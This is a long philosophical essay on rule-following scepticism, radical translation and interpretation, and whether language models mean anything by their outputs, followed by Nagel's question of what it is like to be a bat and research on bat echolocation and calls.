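Another reply appeals to simplicity. The philosopher David Lewis argued that adding is a more natural thing to mean than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it treats two kinds of case differently. Boghossian could see no single notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and physical properties such as electric charge. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that you do not discover what you mean by looking for the simplest explanation of your past answers, because you normally know it without inference.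 This is a good objection to simplicity as an account of how we know our own meanings, but it is much weaker against an outsider who uses simplicity to work out what somebody else means, since the outsider has to rely on inference anyway.

### Kripke's community and McDowell's reply

Kripke's own solution was to stop looking for the fact the sceptic wanted and ask instead when people may say that Jones means addition by "plus". They may say it if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if his mistakes look like ordinary mistakes. This way of talking is useful because someone buying five apples, for example, wants a grocer who counts the same way. The pupil who writes 1004 does not agree with his teachers, so they will not say that he has mastered "+2".

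Boghossian and others replied that the community needs rules too. If people have a rule for when to say "Jones means addition", the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a variant that diverges from it next year. Appealing to many people instead of one does not help much, because a whole community has still done only finitely many sums.

John McDowell thinks the mistake is to assume that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. Wittgenstein supports him, because straight after stating the paradox that any action can be made to fit a rule, he calls it a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what we call "obeying the rule" and "going against it". For example, someone who has learned to add understands "68 plus 57" without first hearing a string of noises and then choosing a function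 for it.

As Ginsborg explains McDowell's view, the sceptic relies on a "sideways-on" perspective, that of someone who does not speak the language or take part in practices such as counting by twos. Such a person could not work out from bare sounds and marks which rule anyone was following. People who take part can know the rule without having to infer it from them.

McDowell's point is about what people can know as long as they stay outside a practice, and he gives no reason why they would have to stay there. It therefore gives less support than it appears to for premise 3, that only those who share a practice can grasp its meanings. Most real outsiders also have more than sounds and marks to go on. An anthropologist at a market, for example, sees who hands over the apples and who complains about the change.

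McDowell treats meaning addition as a basic fact about people, which we cannot explain in terms of their behaviour. This leaves it unclear why those who mean addition nearly always answer 125. Kripke had already called this sort of reply "desperate".

### Ginsborg's child who counts by twos

Ginsborg objects that McDowell describes somebody who already understands "Add 2" and applies that understanding, whereas Wittgenstein's pupil is still learning. The teacher began by guiding his hand as he wrote the numerals from 0 to 9, then waited to see whether he would go on by himself. Children come to grasp the rules largely by continuing series like this, so their ability to continue a series can't always depend on having already grasped the rule.

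Ginsborg imagines a child who has learned to count by twos only by hearing others do it. After 40 she says 42, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may have no idea of adding two, and be unable to say what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40, yet still be quite sure that 42 comes next. Ginsborg uses the term "primitive normativity" for the way the child takes 42 to be right, given what she said before, without relying on a rule. In the same way, you can insist that you should say 125, given your earlier answers, before you have settled what you meant by "plus". On this account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums and to take them as fitting what you did earlier.

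The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even a pattern of answers someone ought to give can fit more than one meaning. The pupil is also just as sure as the child that he is continuing the series correctly. Ginsborg says he is wrong, because 1004 does not fit what he wrote before. Most people will agree with her, but he could say the same about 1002, and neither side would have a further rule to appeal to. Her account is more convincing as a description of learning, because it lets newcomers join a practice before they know its rules.

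None of these replies has won general acceptance. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, attributes this to a clash between two ways of doing philosophy. It seems obvious in my own case that the meaning of "plus" guides my answer, and it seems obvious when I look at other people that they can give answers that are wrong by the meaning of their own words. Lawson thinks these two requirements are compatible but hard to satisfy together, because each is most plausible from a different perspective.

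### Whether a practice needs a community

One can think that meaning requires a practice without having an answer to the sceptic, but it is not obvious that a practice requires several people. Wittgenstein wrote that there could not have been only one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule, and he called obeying a rule, making a report and playing chess "customs". Kripke took "customs" to imply a community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker disagreed in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). In their view, Wittgenstein was contrasting doing something once with doing it regularly, which one person can do alone. A lifelong castaway could follow a rule if he used it as a standard, for instance by checking his work against it and correcting his slips. On their reading, Wittgenstein excluded only rules that nobody else could possibly learn.

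Kripke did not deny that a castaway could follow rules, but he held that when we say so, we are taking the castaway into our community and applying our own tests to him. The two sides therefore agree that we can find rules in the behaviour of someone who has never met us. Baker and Hacker's reading even counts against premise 3, because on their view others could learn any genuine rule. This means only that nothing in the nature of rules prevents others from learning them. A particular learner might still lack the senses or the patience.

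Claudine Verheggen argues that to mean something by their words, speakers must have used words to communicate with somebody, but need not mean what any community means by them. In her view, a speaker gets the idea of being mistaken from dealing with another person and with things they can both perceive. If she is right, two people who used words quite differently could still mean something by them.

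### The common behaviour of mankind

Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is completely strange to her. He asks when she could say that the people there give orders, understand them, obey them or rebel against them. He answers that the common behaviour of mankind is the "system of reference" by which we interpret an unknown language. Suppose a woman says something and a boy brings her a stone. She shakes her head and repeats the words, and he comes back with water, which she drinks. The explorer can guess that the woman asked for water, because she knows how people act when they want one thing and get another. Common human behaviour gives her a starting point for interpreting the language, though it does not give her the meaning of any word.

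In a variation on the case, Wittgenstein imagines people who go about ordinary human activities and make sounds that seem like speech. There is no regular connection between the sounds and what they do, but the sounds still matter, because if someone gags one of the people, their activities fall into confusion. Wittgenstein says there is too little regularity for us to call this a language. On this view, the regularities that would allow an outsider to learn a language are part of what makes it one.

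A regular connection may not be enough either. Wittgenstein also imagines two people yelling and stamping their feet in a way that could be translated, with the right key, into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game. If neither cared who won, for example, the key would be rather poor evidence that they were.

### From practices to outsiders

Even if correctness depends on a practice, it does not follow that we cannot understand some agent. That conclusion also requires that outsiders cannot learn the practice, which the story of the pupil does not show. Every child begins as an outsider to arithmetic. Children learn it through examples, encouragement and correction, provided they react to the teaching more or less as other people do. The pupil reacts differently after 1000, so his lessons fail at that point.

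Even so, we can understand the pupil fairly well. Wittgenstein states the pupil's rule in a single line, and anyone who knows it could predict that he will write 2006 after 2000. The prediction might be wrong, and no number of correct predictions would exclude every rival rule, but the same is true of our predictions about a neighbour who adds as we do. If the sceptic's argument is sound, it applies to everyone, including a speaker who wonders what she means by her own words, so it gives us no special reason to doubt that we could understand lions.

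The argument about rules does not establish that some creatures' natural reactions are so unlike ours that neither side could ever train the other. A defender of the further premise could still claim this, and it may be true, but it is a claim about what they and we can learn.

As a test case, Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* describes people who stack timber in piles of varying heights and sell it at a price proportional to the area each pile covers. They explain that if you buy more timber, you must of course pay more. If someone took a pile two metres high that covered one square metre and spread it out until it was half a metre high, the same logs would cover four square metres and cost four times as much. Wittgenstein imagines doing something like this to show the sellers their mistake. They might be convinced, or they might say that now it is a lot of wood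 and so it costs more. In that case, he thinks, we would presumably say that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* discusses Barry Stroud's reading of the example. According to Stroud, Wittgenstein was avoiding both Gottlob Frege's view, on which the wood sellers must be insane, and a kind of conventionalism that allows for ways of counting and calculating different from our own. Stroud argued that the sellers seem comprehensible at first but become less so as we apply more of our own categories to them. We can see why by asking whether they expect to build a bigger house from the logs after spreading them out, or whether buyers ever spread out their wood and sell it back at a profit. If they answer that the house will be the same size, and still see nothing odd in the price,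 it becomes doubtful that they are charging for an amount of wood at all.

John Canfield criticised Stroud's verdict, and it is open to challenge. A visitor with a tape measure could predict every price from the first day. She could also roughly translate "a lot of wood" as "wood that covers a lot of ground". She would still lack the sellers' reasons, but she might find some. If flat ground were scarce and the price were partly rent for the space the pile took up, the system would be quite sensible. If she found no such explanation, she would have grounds to doubt her own description of what they were doing, including the words "price" and "sell", but not yet to say that their words had a definite meaning she could never learn. Wittgenstein tells us very little about these people, and his one demonstration with the logs involves much less contact with them than Evans-Pritchard had with the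 Azande during his stay.

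## The linguist and the unknown language

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who, unlike a visitor to the wood sellers, has no way to ask people what they mean. She is the first outsider to reach a people whose language is unrelated to any she knows, and she has no dictionary or interpreter. She can observe only what the speakers do and say and what happens around them. Quine called her task radical translation, and he thought she could do it well enough for every practical purpose. But he also thought that several conflicting translations would fit everything she could ever observe, and that no fact would make any one of them correct.

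### Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts

A rabbit runs by, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits, owls and empty bushes and see whether he agrees. Listening to what he says unprompted isn't enough. If his language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", he will use one of them on one occasion and another on the next, and she will never learn that he would have accepted "animal" every time he said "rabbit".

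She needs to know his words for yes and no to do this. Suppose he always answers either "evet" or "yok". She can repeat his statements back to him, and if he usually responds with "evet", it probably means yes. She can also reply to his remarks with each word in turn and see which one he takes more calmly. Gestures would be a poor guide because, as Quine pointed out, Turkish gestures are nearly the reverse of ours.

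She can now collect evidence about what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai". This is a pair of sets, one containing all the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree to the sentence and the other all those that would prompt him to disagree. A stimulation prompts agreement if he would have said no before it and would say yes after it. Without this condition, irrelevant stimulations would count. For example, a man who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will agree all day that someone is, whatever is in front of him. Quine spoke of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

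If the same stimulations prompt the man to agree to "Gavagai" and the linguist to agree to "Rabbit", she can translate one sentence by the other. She still does not know what the word "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Each is present whenever the others are, so the man's answers will be the same on all three translations. Pointing does not help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

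She might try pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. If he says yes, it seems that "gavagai" can't apply to parts, since an ear is not a foot. Quine's answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that she has assumed a translation of "is the same as". If the words she used mean "is part of the same rabbit as", "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on the test, and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always compensate by changing the translation of some other word.

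Quine's second argument was that any body of evidence fits more than one theory, so of two translators who agree about physics, one could attribute their own theory to the speaker and the other an odd rival that makes the same predictions. Noam Chomsky objected that physicists' evidence also fits more than one theory, yet they do not conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that more than one translation would still be possible even after we had settled every fact about nature. But this follows only if meaning depends on no facts about nature except how people would respond to sentences. Someone who thinks that meaning also depends on a speaker's brain, or on his past dealings with rabbits, has no reason to accept Quine's answer.

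### Changing every reference at once

Rabbits and rabbit parts are at least in the same place, but Quine's student Donald Davidson accepted the more extreme result that we can change what every name refers to without changing whether any sentence is true. Williams (2012) gives a general recipe for doing this in *Davidson on reference*. In a small case, the recipe works as follows.

Asa, Beth and Carlo are sitting round a table, with Beth on Asa's left, Carlo on Beth's left and Asa on Carlo's left. On the shifted scheme, each name refers to the person on its usual bearer's left, so "Asa" refers to Beth. To compensate, "is asleep" applies to anyone whose right-hand neighbour is asleep. Suppose only Beth is asleep.

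| Sentence | What makes it true on the usual scheme | What makes it true on the shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asa is asleep" | Asa is asleep | Beth's right-hand neighbour is asleep | False |
| "Beth is asleep" | Beth is asleep | Carlo's right-hand neighbour is asleep | True |
| "Carlo is asleep" | Carlo is asleep | Asa's right-hand neighbour is asleep | False |

Beth's right-hand neighbour is Asa, so the two conditions in the first row always hold or fail together. If Asa nods off, her sentence becomes true on both schemes. In general, let f be a function that pairs each thing with exactly one thing. A name that referred to n now refers to f(n), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to f(x). The two changes cancel out in every sentence, including those with "not" and "and". Williams notes that by this method, when someone pokes a ball in their hand and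 says "that", the word could refer to the Titanic.

One might reply that the ball, unlike the Titanic, has something to do with the speaker's saying "that", but Davidson doubted that anyone could find a causal relation that explains reference for every kind of word. He compared the rival schemes to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The indeterminacy is harmless for someone trying to understand a foreigner, because an interpreter who consistently used the shifted scheme would expect the same utterances as one who used the ordinary scheme. It also applies to native speakers' own words, so it gives them no advantage over the linguist.

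### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson called his own version of the task radical interpretation. His interpreter tries to build a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the speaker's language, that is, the circumstances in which it would be true. As Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes it, her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. Applied to a speaker of German, the procedure goes roughly like this:

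1. She notices that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not at other times.
2. She assumes that when it is raining near him he generally believes that it is.
3. She infers that "Es regnet" is true in his language if and only if it is raining.
4. She looks for words that recur in different sentences and states what each contributes, for example that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" applies to white things.
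5. From these statements she derives truth conditions for sentences she has not yet heard, checks them against what he holds true, and revises the theory where it fails.

The interpreter needs the second step because a person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. If she knew either the meaning or the belief, she could work out the other, but she starts with neither. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, explains that Davidson took his solution, holding one unknown fixed and solving for the other, from decision theory, where Frank Ramsey had faced a similar problem. The interpreter holds belief fixed by relying on the principle of charity, the assumption that the person she is interpreting is largely rational and largely right about the world. Where that assumption would make his behaviour too strange, she attributes a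 mistake to him.

Truth conditions may seem too weak to capture meaning. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives two replies. First, a theory that produced this sentence would have to connect "Schnee" with grass somewhere, and would go wrong as soon as the speaker pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee!" Second, the interpreter wants a theory that would also hold in other circumstances, and this one would fail if snow were some other colour and grass were still green, because "Schnee ist weiss" would then be false.

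Some choices of interpretation remain open. If someone calls emeralds blue, the interpreter can take him to mean green by "blue", or take him to mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought either reading would do, provided she adjusted the rest of her theory to match. She could often find out more, for instance by asking him to sort paint samples, but there may be some trade-offs of this kind that no test could settle.

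### Charity and humanity

Davidson regarded charity as a condition of interpreting anyone. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, separates two strands in it, coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires related beliefs, so we would not say that a woman believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and many other such things. Correspondence means that her simplest beliefs are mostly true and mostly about whatever in her surroundings causes them.

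But a belief has many causes. When she thinks "rabbit", the rabbit is one cause, and so are the light from its fur and the pattern on her retina. Davidson argued that it takes a second person to pick out the relevant cause, a process he called triangulation. The interpreter and the speaker react to the same thing and notice each other's reactions, and the belief is about that thing. He concluded that only creatures who communicate can have thoughts, and that animals without language therefore have none.

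Psychologists have produced evidence that people are less rational than charity seems to require. In one experiment, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. They must turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right choice is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenters could identify this as a mistake only because they already assumed that their subjects understood the instructions and were trying to follow them. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the subjects were rational enough for the experimenters to understand them, and that may not require much rationality.

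Richard Grandy thought that charity, understood as making people right as often as possible, gives the wrong results. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) he imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is out in the garden, and he is a philosopher. To make Paul right, we would take him to mean the man in the garden. But Paul has never seen that man, and it is far more sensible to say that he has made an understandable mistake about the one in front of him. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which we should, as far as possible, attribute to people beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world as ours do.

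The principle of humanity suits the Azande better than the principle of charity does. Evans-Pritchard only had to see how someone raised among the Azande, with the oracle's verdicts as evidence, could come to believe accusations of witchcraft. He did not have to find a meaning for "witch" that made the accusations true. The principle of humanity is harder to apply to other species, because the interpreter has to ask what she would believe in the speaker's place, and her answer may be unreliable if the speaker finds its way by smell.

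### Lewis's Karl

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what affects him and how he would respond to anything we did. From these facts we have to work out what Karl believes and wants, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six constraints that Lewis placed on the solution.

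| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl mostly believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and circumstances |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow in a simple, uniform way from a finite set of rules |
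| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs, desires and meanings stay the same whichever language we describe them in |

Lewis worked out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour, including his speech, whereas Davidson had made language central. The order matters for a creature that acts intelligently but says little, because Lewis's interpreter could make a good deal of progress before the creature spoke.

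Lewis allowed that some small indeterminacies might remain, such as that between rabbits and rabbit stages. But he did not think two solutions could satisfy all six constraints perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs. If someone produced such a pair, he said, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is more a statement of confidence than an argument, because it rules out any counterexample in advance. He later added a constraint of naturalness, which he also used against quus. Under this constraint, "rabbit" refers to rabbits because they form a more natural class than undetached rabbit parts do.

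Lewis's problem requires that we and Karl agree fairly well about what is reasonable to believe and worth wanting, but not that we share a practice with him. Nobody has ever had the complete physical facts about a person, though developers have something close to them for a neural network. David Chalmers has suggested a project similar to Lewis's for AI systems.

### A language nobody could translate

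Davidson also used interpretation to argue that no language could be completely closed to us. Some philosophers and linguists held that each people has a conceptual scheme, a way of organising experience, and that some schemes are so different that nobody could translate between them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) noticed that these writers described the foreign schemes in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that Hopi, a Native American language, could not be "calibrated" with English, yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

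According to the argument, we can treat a creature's noises as assertions only if we suppose that it has many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, including the intention to present itself as believing what it says. We can hardly attribute such complicated states to it unless we can translate its words. So evidence that we could not translate any of its words would also be evidence that it was not speaking.

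Davidson admitted that the case was still obscure. He asked what, other than our ability to translate it, could make something a conceptual scheme. The usual answer was that a scheme fits experience or reality, but in his view a set of sentences that fits all the evidence is just a set that is true. An untranslatable scheme would therefore have to be largely true. He thought we could not make sense of this, because our best account of truth in a language, Alfred Tarski's, relies on translating its sentences into ours.

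Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating it. If they told us so, we might begin to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On Davidson's view, by contrast, either we could interpret much of what the lion said, or we would have no grounds for thinking it could talk.

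Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this makes reality depend on what our minds can grasp. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk and reason but never understand general relativity. If one of them argued that there could be no truths beyond their concepts, we could see that he was wrong. There might be beings who understand truths we can't, just as we understand truths these people can't, and we would be just as wrong to deny it.

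A defender of Davidson can point out that Nagel's nine-year-olds would understand us when we talked about dinner or the weather. They would recognize us as speakers and notice that we also said things they could not follow. This is a partial failure of translation, and Davidson argues mainly against the possibility of a total one. Nagel's example is therefore a good reason to think that some of what a cleverer creature said might be permanently beyond us, but a weaker reason to think that all of it would be.

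Something could also be a language without our being able to recognise it as one. Archaeologists treated the Linear B tablets from Knossos as writing for half a century before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952, so people can have good evidence of a language well before they can translate it. Ellis finds that Davidson assumes minds can be interpreted and offers little independent support for this. Without that assumption, his argument establishes only when we would be justified in calling something a speaker, and a creature we had no reason to call a speaker might still be one.

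### Learning a language with a stick and a leaf

Linguists do learn languages from speakers with whom they share no other language. Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate this before an audience, and the American linguist Daniel Everett has continued the practice. Everett had learned Pirahã in the Brazilian Amazon from people who spoke almost no Portuguese, though missionaries had already studied the language. At the University of Michigan in 2013, he met a woman without being told what language she spoke. He spoke to her only in Pirahã, so that neither could fall back on English. He held up objects such as a stick and a leaf, repeated what she said and wrote it down. Then he showed her one object and two of the same kind, and acted out simple events to get whole sentences. By the end of the session, he had some vocabulary and the beginnings of a grammar.

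The method depends on things the speaker does without instruction. When Everett holds up a stick and looks at her expectantly, she looks at the stick too, and each of them knows that the other is looking at it. Psychologists call this joint attention, and human infants begin to follow other people's gaze and to point at things around their first birthday. She takes him to be asking what the thing is called, not what it weighs or whether she wants it. He takes her answer to be a word for sticks, not for stages of them. Quine had noted that his own linguist also assumes the speaker is enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. The speaker also knows what a foreign language is, is willing to teach hers, and can correct Everett's pronunciation.

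First translations can still be mistaken. Everett at first took three Pirahã words to mean "one", "two" and "many". In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2008, speakers who saw a growing row of objects used the first word only for a single one. When the row started at ten and shrank, they used the same word for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "a small amount". Unlike Quine's rabbit parts, this rival translation predicted different behaviour, so an experiment could test it.

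Fieldwork of this kind is strong evidence against the version of premise 3 that says only those who already belong to a practice can grasp its meanings. It does not show what would happen with a creature that never looked where we pointed. An interpreter could still record what such a creature did and when, as Lewis's interpreter does with Karl, but she would lose her quickest way to find out what it was talking about.

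### Interpreting a language model

A language model presents almost the reverse difficulty. It writes fluent English, so no one needs to translate it, but it is not obvious that it means anything by what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it does not in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

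They support the first premise with the example of a woman called Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat, but most people would say that her statement was false. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, explains why she spoke.

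To support the second premise, they point out that a model handles numbered tokens and is trained to predict the next one. The same kind of network can learn sequences of amino acids, and they see nothing in the network that marks its tokens as words. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the network's first step. Later layers adjust each token's numbers according to the words around it, and researchers have used those numbers to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The model therefore treats the two kinds of bat differently, though this doesn't settle whether it has two concepts.

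Several philosophers think a model's words can have meaning without intentions of Sita's kind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a web page that wrongly credits him with Gödel's theorem. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also gets its words from a community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, and that a model cannot intend even this. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), drop the requirement of intentions. They argue that we should not assume theories of human meaning apply unchanged to machines, and propose that a system can refer to the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object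 that for a name like "Muhammad" the dominant source might be a famous boxer, so a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a problem for the proposal as it stands, though a version that also considered the surrounding conversation might avoid it.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies mean something although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not preserve the meaning of its source text. Suppose people had written the same sentences in English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. The model would have learned the same weights and produced the same output, so, they argue, it cannot be responding to meaning. But a photocopier would also have made the same marks if the original had been in English\*,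 and they agree that its copies have meaning. The difference is that a model composes new sentences, and the disagreement is really about whether these can inherit a meaning as copies do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers give a model's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They grant that people can gain knowledge this way. If a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", a sensible reader takes the word to mean the animals, because that makes the answer relevant and true. Davidson's interpreter does much the same with a person, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the model's output has no correct interpretation for the reader to find.

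Davidson's procedure is hard to apply to a model that receives only text. His interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. A model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, so it can be hard to say which sentences it holds true. It also perceives no weather, so an interpreter has nothing to compare with its assertion "It is raining". A model that receives pictures from a camera is a better subject, since an interpreter can change what is in front of the camera and see whether the model's descriptions change too.

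M. Beatrice Fazi has suggested that a language model builds a self-contained world that does not refer to ours. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against her and holds that a model's words are about the one world we share with it. Davidson's argument makes it hard to say what a wholly separate world would be, but it does not show that a model's words refer to ours. They might not refer to anything, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe.

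A more modest possibility is that models have some contents that we lack. In a later paper, Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for content that human beings do not or cannot express, and think it plausible that sophisticated AI systems have it. This is compatible with Davidson's argument, since a system could have a few such contents among many that we can translate. If the system's output is ordinary English, its alien contents are more likely to be in its internal states than in its sentences, and neither Quine's linguist nor Davidson's interpreter would examine those states.

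Some contents that look alien may be familiar ones under the wrong label. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist with an image classifier that learned the label "wolf" from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then applied it to snowy landscapes. The comparison holds for the training photographs, because nothing in them separates wolves from snow. But wolves and snow, unlike rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, can occur apart, so a researcher can find out which one the label tracks by showing the classifier a photograph of a wolf on grass.

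## What science can and cannot say about being a bat

A linguist can learn the word for a stick without knowing how the stick looks to the person teaching her. Quine, Davidson and Lewis asked how an interpreter could find out what a speaker means, believes and wants, and none of them required her to know what it is like to be that speaker. Nagel asked about experience directly in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He argued that we can form only a sketchy idea of what a bat's experience is like, however much we learn about its brain and behaviour.

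### Nagel's argument

Nagel defines an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. "What it is like" here means how things are for the organism itself, not what the experience resembles in our own lives. Nagel assumed that bats are conscious, since they are mammals. He chose them because most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation, detecting objects from the echoes of their own rapid, high-pitched shrieks.

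Nagel argued that imagining webbed arms, a mouth full of insects and a day spent hanging upside down in an attic told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Our imagination draws on our own experience, and he thought that no amount of adding to, subtracting from or altering that experience would produce the bat's. We can still describe the bat's experience in general terms. Bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and they perceive the space in front of them through sonar. But Nagel believed that each of these experiences also has a specific character that we cannot conceive.

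Nagel treats a point of view as a type that anyone similar enough to the subject can take up, so his argument does not depend on experience being private to each individual. One person can often tell what another is feeling because they are similar in this way, but this gets harder the less alike they are. Nagel thought he had no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that such a person presumably had none to his.

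Science does not remove the difficulty, because scientists usually come to understand a thing better by relying less on how it appears to human senses. A Martian who could not see could still learn what lightning is, since there is more to lightning than the way it looks. Nagel could not see how this would work for experience, because nothing seems to remain of what it is like to be a bat if we leave out the bat's point of view. A description that any creature could understand would therefore take us further from the experience.

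Nagel claimed that we do not yet understand how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states of the body, could be true. He wrote that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that physicalism is false. We are in the position of an early Greek philosopher told that matter is energy, who could not have understood the statement. We might still have evidence for physicalism. Suppose someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. He has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how. In a fiftieth-anniversary edition of the essay, Nagel (2024) suggested, as "pure speculation", that an experience and the brain state that goes with it may be the inner and outer aspects of a single thing for which we have no concept yet.

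### What researchers have learned from outside

Physics explains much of what a bat can learn from echoes. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres a second and has to go out and come back, so an echo that arrives t seconds after the call comes from an object 343t/2 metres away. For a moth one metre away, the delay is about six thousandths of a second. In experiments described in Acoustics Today (2017), researchers trained big brown bats to notice when this delay kept changing from one call to the next. Under some conditions, the bats detected changes of a small fraction of a microsecond, and even a whole microsecond corresponds to only about a sixth of a millimetre of distance.

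The pitch of the echo carries information about motion. If a bat calls at 60,000 hertz while flying towards a tree at five metres a second, the echo reaches it about 1,800 hertz higher, for the same reason an approaching ambulance's siren sounds higher. Insects' wings also affect the echo. According to Allen-Hermanson, in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, some bats choose their prey by how fast it beats its wings and get better at this with training.

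The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that bats may in effect see with their ears, because they need the same kind of internal model of where things are as we do. The neuroscientist James Simmons, however, thinks that bats only partly turn their calls and echoes into a spatial display like that of vision, and that the timing of their neural responses directly affects what they perceive.

Bats also call to one another, and these calls contain more information than people can hear in them. Prat, Taub and Yovel (2016), in *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior*, recorded 22 Egyptian fruit bats around the clock for 75 days. Nearly all the calls these bats make to each other in the roost come from squabbles, and they sound much alike to human ears. Trained students watched videos of the bats and noted who was calling, to whom, what the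 quarrel was about and how it ended. Only 14,863 of the 162,376 recordings went into the analysis, mainly because the students left out any call whose caller was in doubt. The calls that remained were all made by seven adult females. A computer program then built statistical models of the sound frequencies typical of each caller, addressee, context and outcome, and the team tested the models on calls that had not been used to build them.

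| What the program had to identify | Options | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller | 7 | 71% | 14% |
| The addressee (for the female with the most recordings) | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| The context: food, an unwanted mating attempt, a confrontation between perched neighbours, or a squabble in the sleeping cluster | 4 | 61% | 25% |
| The outcome: the two bats part or stay together | 2 | 62% | 50% |

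If some bats quarrelled mostly about food, the program might have identified the context only by recognising the caller. The team checked this by analysing each caller separately, and average accuracy for context rose to 75%. The result for addressees is weaker, and part of it came from a difference between calls to males and calls to females. Prat and colleagues did not test whether the bats themselves use any of this information. Still, the researchers found the information without taking the bats' point of view. The students only had to recognise a quarrel over food when they saw one, which is not difficult for people because they quarrel over food too.

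### Akins and the wingflapper

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thought detailed neuroscience might show how much of a viewpoint a bat has. In "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" (1993), as Salzani (2022) explains in *Looking at Bats*, she called bats myopic because the sonar of most species reaches only about three metres, and boring because they repeat the same hunting sequence of searching, approaching and catching. A bat changes its calls at each stage and, on Akins's account, drops the information it no longer needs. Just before the catch, it knows precisely how far away the insect is, but probably little else.

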